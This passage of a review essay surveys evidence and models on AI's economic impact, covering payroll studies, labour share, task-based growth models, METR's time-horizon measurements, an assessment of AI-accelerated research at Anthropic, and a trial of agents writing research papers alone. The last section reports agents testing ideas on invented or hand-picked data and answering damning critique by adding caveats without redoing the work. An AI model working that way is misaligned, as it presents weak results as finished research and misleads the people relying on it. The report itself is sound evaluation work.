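In Esposito and Zhang's model, these records might look bad early on even if AI eventually creates as much work as it destroys, because an established firm can cut the hours behind a product it already sells, while a new product needs development and customers before it needs staff. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, which recruits people to produce training data for AI developers, so they have some stake in the idea that AI creates paid work.

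In the model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing and checking together cost less than a person's time. This condition expresses Frey's verification tax as an equation. Suppose AI reduces the work behind a product from 100 hours a week to 95. The firm then needs to sell about 5% more to keep everyone busy, and finding those customers takes time. In the model, sales are assumed to close the gap at a rate of 20% a year, so closing half of it takes about three and a half years. AI also makes new products easier to start. Founders do most of the early work themselves, without appearing on anyone's payroll, and hire later.

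Esposito and Zhang then raise the efficiency of AI computing by 50% and cut the effort of starting a project by 25%. The effect on paid hours depends heavily on how fast the efficiency gain arrives:

| | Gain arrives at once | Gain spreads over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in paid hours | 4.6%, immediately | 0.23%, after almost four years |
| Hours return to their starting level | after 3 years | after almost 7 years |
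| Hours after 15 years | 0.32% higher | 0.32% higher |

If established firms could expand their sales instantly, even the sudden gain would reduce hours by only 0.07%, so almost all of the losses come from the slow growth in sales.

A fall of 0.23% would be roughly 370,000 of America's 160 million payroll jobs, which is too small to stand out from the normal ups and downs over several years. Esposito and Zhang looked for such a fall in official data on 72 industries up to early 2026. Industries more exposed to language models lost slightly more jobs at existing workplaces, but the difference was smaller than its standard error. They point out that they would expect this result both in their slow-diffusion case and if AI has had no effect on payrolls. The data do rule out their sudden case, since nobody has seen a fall of 4.6%.

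Payroll records may also miss new work. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that found 10 to 20% more new firms in industries where AI helps founders most. The number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. Most of those businesses are part-time, and many would have appeared without AI. If new work takes one to three years to reach the payroll records, the model's fall of 0.23% would appear in them as a fall of 0.6 to 1%.

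The model shows well why we can learn little from payroll totals so far, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a recovery. The long-run result depends on an assumption about how much less people choose to work as they get richer. If people cut back more than the model assumes, hours are still about 0.5% below their starting level after 15 years. AI also improves only once in the model, and every task it takes over still needs some human checking. Those assumptions exclude the scenario that worries supporters of the break view, in which AI keeps improving and needs less checking each year.

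Hiring by occupation distinguishes a slow effect from no effect better than payroll totals do, because the model implies that a slow effect would appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs. The ADP records therefore somewhat favor slow diffusion, though the doubts about education remain.

### Workers' share of income

Employee pay and benefits fell from about 58% of American gross domestic income (the total that people and firms earn from production) in 1970 to about 52% in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so generative AI can't explain that decline.

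Economists have several other explanations. Autor and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argued that sales had shifted towards a few very profitable companies that spend little of their revenue on wages. Others stress the offshoring of labour-intensive work. Accounting also matters, because statisticians now treat software and research as investment, which adds to the income they credit to capital. All these causes could still be contributing.

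AI could lower employees' share of gross domestic income further without replacing any workers. Gross domestic income includes the cost of equipment wearing out, and AI chips lose their value quickly, so a boom in data centres increases the part that doesn't go to employees. The large profits of chip makers and cloud companies also increase that part. Growth in businesses without employees lowers the share too, because their owners' earnings don't count as employee pay. The 1.56 million such businesses added in 2024, with average receipts of $57,600 each, would lower it by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

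*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, found that pay has lagged in occupations exposed to AI, as would be expected if firms were keeping AI's gains by holding down wages. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in those that use Claude most, with no effect on employment. The gap was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and insignificant for top earners.

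This is almost the reverse of what the payroll studies found. The pattern by income is also suspicious, because low-paid workers had unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, when employers were short of staff, and their wage growth would probably have slowed after 2023 even without AI. The ADP and Danish records show changes in employment but not in wages, though the ADP figures cover only base pay and so would miss cuts to bonuses.

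### What would be different in kind

Displacement, a long wait for gains and a falling labour share all have precedents, so none of them alone would make AI different in kind. The break view's stronger claim is that AI may not reinstate workers in new tasks. Earlier machines left people with tasks the machines could not do, such as loading raw materials or operating the equipment. Tawil reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that AI may not leave such tasks, because it is improving in many fields at once and quickly overcoming its weaknesses. A displaced worker who retrains may therefore find AI already doing the new job. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, automation (I) would advance as fast as the creation of new tasks (N), or faster. If it advanced faster for long enough, labour's share would fall towards zero, a case that economists study with separate growth models.

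Tawil also describes the opposing positions. Some economists and technologists expect richer customers to spend more on things they want from other people, such as care, teaching and live performance. Others take the continuity view and expect workers to have decades to adjust. They disagree with Amodei mainly about the speed of AI progress and adoption, and job records from the past four years can't settle that disagreement.

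The records can show whether losses are spreading from beginners to experienced staff, who have the knowledge that AI supposedly lacks. The two main American trackers disagree on this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no gap for experienced workers in ADP's payrolls comparable to the one for beginners. Revelio Labs, which applies their method to online career profiles, put the gap in August 2026 at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations. It also found that AI-related jobs had grown by 19% since November 2022, compared with 3% for all other jobs.

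## Growth models of what full automation would change

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, enough to raise it roughly twentyfold. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them changed the growth rate for long. He mentions one pessimistic explanation, that growth would have slowed without each new invention and AI is just the next one to keep it at 2%. Anyone who expects AI to raise the rate has to explain why its effect would differ from that of electricity or computers.

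Growth models make such explanations precise. They can show which assumptions lead to a break from the historical pattern, but testing those assumptions takes outside evidence. Whether they predict a break depends largely on how much the economy gains when machines do some tasks almost for free and others not at all.

### What free software would add

The standard model treats output as a combination of many tasks, such as writing code, driving lorries and nursing patients. If y_i is the amount of task i, total output is

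Y = (Σ y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one task with another. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use roughly 10 × σ per cent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, they spend a smaller share of their budget on the task that became cheaper. Every task is then a potential weak link, because no amount of one can make up for having none of another.

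Suppose that tasks making up a share s of total costs become free and unlimited while the rest stay as they were. Writing p for (1−σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1, turns the formula into Y^(−p) = Σ y_i^(−p). In a competitive economy, each task's share of costs equals its share of that sum. As the free tasks grow without limit their terms shrink to zero, so a share s of the sum disappears:

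Y_new^(−p) = (1 − s) · Y_old^(−p)

Raising both sides to the power −1/p gives

Y_new / Y_old = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. For all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a third of GDP, or half of what workers earn. The formula gives these factors by which output would rise:

| σ | Free software (2% of costs) | Free cognitive work (a third of costs) | Free tasks worth half of costs |
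|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 5.1 | 16 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. An AI that did every desk job perfectly and at no cost might raise output by 20% or multiply it by five, depending on σ, which economists have not measured well.

Most studies estimate how easily machines in general replace workers in general. One review of these studies found an average of 0.3, and recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ, because firms replace workers partly by moving whole tasks to machines. They set σ at 0.3. They also note that the share of business income earned by computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as a σ below 1 implies. But σ could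 change when a task becomes almost free, because firms then have far more reason to redesign their products around it.

The formula also leaves out the workers who would no longer be needed for the free tasks. If they and their equipment could all move into the remaining tasks, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). With σ at 0.3, free cognitive work would then raise output by 78% instead of 19%. Few accountants could easily become electricians, so the real gain would probably fall between those two figures.

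Weak links make losses much bigger than gains. With σ at 0.5, losing nine-tenths of the country's software would cut output by about 15%, while unlimited software would add only 2%. Jones worries about AI for this reason. Its benefits are delayed until other tasks catch up, but someone who used it to hack the financial system could do a lot of damage at once.

### What automation added in the past

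Jones and Tonetti first apply the task model to American growth since 1950. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving while people working without them hardly do. A farm that bought a combine harvester in the year it matched the cost of hired hands was no better off that year, but later harvesters were better and later farmhands were not. In symbols,

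growth in total factor productivity = b + s_K · (g_K − g_L)

where g_K and g_L are the yearly improvements of machines and people at their own tasks, s_K is capital's share of income, and b is growth from people's improvement and everything else. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put b at no more than −0.1% and the gap between machines and people at no less than 3.6 points. Capital's share was 35%, so 0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1 gives the 1.2% a year that official data record.

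They also calculate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have been lost if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if their existing kinds of machines had kept improving. The tasks still done by hand would have limited overall productivity.

The weakest part of this accounting is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By its estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the claim that machines account for most growth would lose nearly all its support.

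### A slow future and a fast one

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output grows, and a share of the larger output pays for more research. They run the model with two sets of numbers. The slow case assumes that AI continues the past pattern, with machines improving as fast as they have in private business as a whole. The fast case assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

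| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines beyond that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060 |

Income becomes infinite in the model when machines take over the last weak link, although the equations no longer describe anything real at that point. This happens only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people become more productive. In the slow case, the paths with and without that last 3% are indistinguishable for 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures this century which path the economy was on.

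Another problem with the fast case is that it begins at 4.2% growth, about double the long-run American rate, so it doesn't describe the economy of 2026. In newer simulations that Jones presented in May 2026, the fast case starts at 4.7% and reaches 13% by 2040.

Whether growth settles down or explodes depends on the strength of the loop, which Jones and Tonetti reduce to one number:

Φ ≈ (g_L + x/(1−σ)) / g

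Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate, which they set at 3%. In the slow case, x is 0.5% and Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. In the fast case, x is 4% and Φ is about 2. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φn/(1−Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is population growth. Their more exact figure for Φ in the slow case is 0.95, which gives growth of 19% a year when n is 1%, though the economy approaches that rate very slowly.

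Even the slow case is close to the threshold for explosive growth, so small errors in the parameters could change the outcome. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the same approximation lifts Φ to 1.3, which would eventually make growth explode in the "more of the same" economy too. Jones and Tonetti's calculation is better evidence that weak links delay a break than that they prevent one.

### Objections to the pace of automation

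Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that there is "nothing particularly “AI” about the model". In the model, new ideas raise productivity on every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Firms would indeed do this, since fixing bottlenecks earns the highest returns. But inventors have always had that incentive, and the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects their efforts. For the objection to change the forecast, AI would have to make research better at solving hard tasks, not just increase the amount of research.

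Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" whose number grows with investment in AI, which would remove the drag from a slowly growing human workforce. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do, so adding digital workers amounts to predicting that machines will become good enough at many tasks at once. This prediction about technology may well be right, but it needs its own evidence.

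A more damaging objection is that machines in Jones and Tonetti's model take over tasks but never help people with the tasks that stay human. An electrician who photographs a fuse box and gets a diagnosis from AI is still the weak link, but works faster. If AI speeds up bottleneck work in this way, growth should pick up sooner than in either simulation. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building them into a model.

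Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around 2030, after which the remaining weak links will be things like energy rather than people. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change. The mechanism is sound, because σ limits growth mainly through tasks that only people, who improve slowly, can do. The 2030 date is much less well supported, because the evidence for it comes largely from AI's progress on cognitive work, with some demonstrations of robot dexterity, and neither shows that a robot could soon rewire an old house as cheaply as an electrician.

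### When AI also does the research

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found in 2019 that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and the search for new ideas. As Jones and Tonetti note, they also warned that bottlenecks could hold growth back. The usual equation for ideas is

dA/dt = ν · R^λ · A^φ

where A is the stock of ideas, R is research effort, ν is a constant and λ measures how much extra effort adds. If φ is below zero, ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. While people do the research, R can grow only as fast as the supply of researchers, and growth in A settles down. If AI does the research, R can grow along with A, since better algorithms let the same chips do the work of more researchers. Setting R equal to A makes the growth rate of ideas ν · A^(λ+φ−1). It speeds up for ever if λ/(1−φ) is above 1 and fades if it is below.

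For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and φ = −2, which gives a ratio of one third. With that ratio, research alone could not sustain the explosion, and faster growth would also need machines to take over production. AI research may have a different ratio. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models it separately, which is one of the changes Coey wanted. The paper splits progress into the share of research tasks that AI can do and how much research AI does per unit of computing. Simpler models treat researchers as interchangeable, which would mean that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding students would not make up for the difference in ability, and neither would running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher.

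*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. A feedback loop means that a system's output helps improve the system, as it does with most technologies. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI speeds up its own progress with no growth in staff or chips. An intelligence explosion means that capabilities become infinite in finite time. AI companies report that their models already speed up research, but because the companies have also been buying chips at a record rate, these reports establish only a feedback loop.

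Physical work limits how much AI can speed up research in most sciences. Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all the non-physical work, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026).

Automating production may matter more than automating research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automated research would speed up the change but might not bring it about alone. Once machines do everything, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and its growth rate is roughly

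growth = i · q − δ

where i is the share of output that goes into new machines, q is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines and δ is the rate at which they wear out. Jones and Tonetti's figures for today's economy are 20% for i, 0.4 for q and 5% for δ, which gives only 3%. If each dollar of machines produced two dollars a year, growth would be 35%. Full automation therefore produces a spectacular break only if the machines are also cheap for what they make, or if people invest far more. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, adds that land, energy or materials could run short first. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's interactive model, lets users vary assumptions about computing, algorithms and automation and see what happens to the economy.

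### Wages when no weak link is left

Automation can raise pay while some weak links remain. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more of them and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and reading them faster makes a radiologist's other work more valuable. Uber drivers are in a worse position, because a self-driving car can do nearly the whole job.

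If machines can do every task, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. If the machine costs $2 an hour, the person's wage is also $2 an hour. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe wages as a race between automation and the building of new capital, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their account, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough that there is always enough work for people, but they collapse if machines catch up with everything people can do.

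Wages may fall before that point. With fixed supplies of labour and capital, *AGI Scenarios*, a version of the same paper, finds a threshold of automation that matters for wages. Below it, there are enough tasks that machines can't do to employ everyone at a premium. Above it, some people have to compete with machines at tasks the machines can do, which lowers everyone's pay. The paper mentions priests, judges and lawmakers as people whose work might partly escape this competition.

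Total pay can still rise while the labour share falls if output grows enough. If the share fell from 60% to 3%, output would have to grow more than twentyfold for total pay to rise. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, scarce natural resources and which inputs new technology makes more productive.

### Competence, coordination and the size of firms

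Most of these models treat the economy as a list of tasks and include little about who organises them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, models workers and AI agents in competing firms and distinguishes competence from coordination. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, while coordination is the ability to work with others without losing information or working toward different goals.

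In their worked example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, so a low average in either skill pulls it down sharply. Either specialist alone has a competence of 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill, giving it a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 on both would be more competent than either specialist, but a team of its copies would produce less per member than the mixed human team if the copies coordinated no better than the humans.

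Competence raises output per worker at any size of firm, but coordination decides how big a firm should get. In the example, the best number of workers is

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score. The human specialists have a c of 0.75 and work best in groups of six. At 0.9 the best size is 16 or 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 and above there is no best size, because every extra worker makes the others more productive, and a firm keeps growing until its market is full. AI agents might cross that line because copies of one model can share their entire working memory and have no careers of their own to protect.

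If this is right, AI could become steadily more competent for years with little visible effect on the structure of industry, then change it abruptly once agents coordinate well enough for firms made up mostly of AI to undercut the rest. Stable employment records would then be weak evidence about what comes next. Nobody knows whether the threshold is within reach. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87% of tasks, often because they lost context or misunderstood one another, but newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested. The paper presents its scenarios as consequences of its economic model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

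### Anthropic's three scenarios and Coyle's reply

Anthropic's economic research institute published the most detailed set of near-term scenarios in September 2026. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, attach no probabilities to them. These are the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
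| *Assumed:* share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| *Assumed:* productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | over 120% |
| *Assumed:* new human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, against a world without AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
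| Pay in all other jobs, against a world without AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The model uses a σ of 0.5 and gives AI no direct effect on manual work, so workers such as electricians and nursing assistants become the bottleneck and their pay rises sharply. The American economy has grown by more than 15.4% a year only during the mobilisation for the Second World War, and the extreme scenario's assumptions are just as unusual. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of all tasks in mid-2026 at about 1.4%. That share would have to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years to match the extreme scenario, but only triple to match the modest one.

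The scenarios assume recursive self-improvement rather than derive it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, suggests that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario. In the model, though, research adds almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The model has no loop from new ideas to better AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any self-improvement is already built into the productivity gains they assume. The scenario therefore shows how very fast AI progress would affect the economy, but gives no reason to expect such progress.

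Wages depend heavily on how fast the economy can build machines, much as in Korinek and Suh's model. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7% above its path without AI. If the supply of capital responds much less to higher returns, the average wage is 9.2% below that path. If investors supply all the capital firms want with no rise in returns, the average wage is 30.1% above it.

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, replied to the scenarios in December 2026 in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Coyle argues that such models focus on supply. They estimate how much more the economy could produce but seldom include what people would want it for. Printing put monastery scribes out of work and electricity ended the trade in whale oil, but printing is now 0.5% of British GDP and electricity generation about 2%. Both are indispensable,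 but neither drives growth any more. If AI succeeds, Coyle expects its share of the economy to shrink in the same way, while spending moves towards human relationships, trust and handmade things.

Much of this is compatible with the models. A σ below 1 already means that people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever becomes cheap, so Jones and Tonetti would also expect AI's share to fall eventually. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge a different gap on the demand side, which is that their model can't produce a slump in which laid-off workers spend less and cause further layoffs. Such a slump could make the extreme scenario much worse than the model predicts.

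Coyle's criticism is stronger against the model's fixed list of tasks. Printing and electricity mattered mostly for things that nobody had wanted before, such as novels, newspapers and films. Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks because, in a model where every task is essential, each one adds a weak link and can lower output. They count inventions only as better ways of doing old tasks. That simplification works for tasks like tilling and threshing, but it omits the new products and occupations that have historically given displaced workers other work.

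## Tests of how much work AI does without supervision

Growth models have to assume how much work AI will take over, but tests can measure how much it does now without supervision. The results bear on whether AI differs in kind from earlier general-purpose technologies, because steam engines and spreadsheets could not decide what to do next. An agent that needs a new instruction every few minutes is a better tool, but its owner still has to direct it, much as a machinist directs a lathe. An agent that could work for weeks on a problem nobody had broken into steps would be much harder to fit into the historical pattern.

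### How METR times a task

METR, the group that ran the trials with software developers, also publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in a skilled person's time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time, roughly

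P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

A 50% success rate is low for most jobs, and a stricter standard makes the horizon much shorter. If β were 1, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but estimating a 99% horizon would require many more short tasks than METR has.

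The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success rates also vary from task to task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, METR looked at its record on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those, but finding out takes trial and error.

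The people METR times also start each task without prior context. Someone who has worked on the same software for years would often be much quicker, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that person does in a day.

### Results up to November 2026

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's first estimate, which covered 2019 to 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

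The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and when METR (2026) enlarged its earlier task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

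The trend could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Most involve software, and nearly all have a clear goal that a program can check. METR found that agents did substantially worse when graders judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It therefore included some work that calls for judgement in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score,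 but from a much lower starting point.

### AI that helps to build AI

On the break view, AI research is the most important work an agent could do, because recursive self-improvement depends on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions tests in which agents have beaten human experts at parts of this work, such as speeding up the training of a small language model and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In each case a program scored the result, so the agents could try many versions and keep whichever scored best.

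OpenAI said in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, doesn't mention this.

Measuring how much AI adds to a researcher's daily work has become harder. Developers now often run several agents at once, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes, so the time one task takes is a less useful measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of another method. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and eight hours of active work to speed up a script that further trains an existing model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the model alone.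 The pilot covered a single task with a number to improve, the kind of work that suits AI best.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

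Their main yardstick was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They compared progress since October 2025 with the pace before then:

| Estimate | Progress relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Margin of error (95% confidence) | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
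| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

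Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The 80% guess is the hardest to check, because METR's reasons for it were among the deletions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes METR to imply that the unseen evidence is stronger than what METR could publish, and it may well be. But METR also says that much of the unseen evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The clearest signs of acceleration are in models that only Anthropic can use.

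News reports simplified METR's finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR estimated how fast the models are improving at well-specified tasks.

### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling implies an enormous gain for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because better algorithms make that compute go further. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. Let a be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. For total progress to double, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor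 of

m = 1 + 1/a

which is 3 if a is a half and 2.5 if a is two-thirds. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's estimate.

Finding better algorithms takes both research work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each. Without extra computing, doubling progress would then take four times as much research work, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the gain needed today is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

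The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Staff estimates like these have been badly wrong before, as when METR's first group of developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by nearly 40 percentage points. The square-root assumption also lets extra research work make up for scarce computing without limit, which weak links would prevent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited research work could only double algorithmic progress, which is less than the factor of 2.5 or 3. If METR's estimate is right, AI must also be easing the shortage of computing, perhaps by choosing better experiments.

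All of this measures how much AI helps researchers who still direct the work. Even an extrapolation that Mowshowitz cites projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research only by mid-2027.

### Papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents working alone on whole research projects. Their study is part of CRUX, a series Kapoor and Narayanan help run that tests AI on long, realistic tasks. In an earlier round, included in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built and published a mobile app with almost no help.

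For the research test, the team found two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public, so an AI agent could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables has drifted from what a model learned. The team gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. They could judge it closely because they had spent months on the same question.

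Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both regularly asked AI reviewers for criticism, and when it was damning they added caveats instead of starting again. Both stopped with more than half their model budget unspent.

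Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team says it doubts that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced its choice of questions. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. These objections would matter more if the scores had been close. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that this agent used up its whole model budget in about two days.

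A better reason for caution is that stronger models have since appeared. The team also could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their co-authors beforehand, and some of the co-authors' predictions about the agents were also wrong. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

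The agents that beat human experts at parts of AI research were given a goal and a way to score it. The CRUX agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer worth publishing, and they failed mainly at that. Progress in AI may not need this skill very often. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement of a known score.

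### Work that someone has to accept

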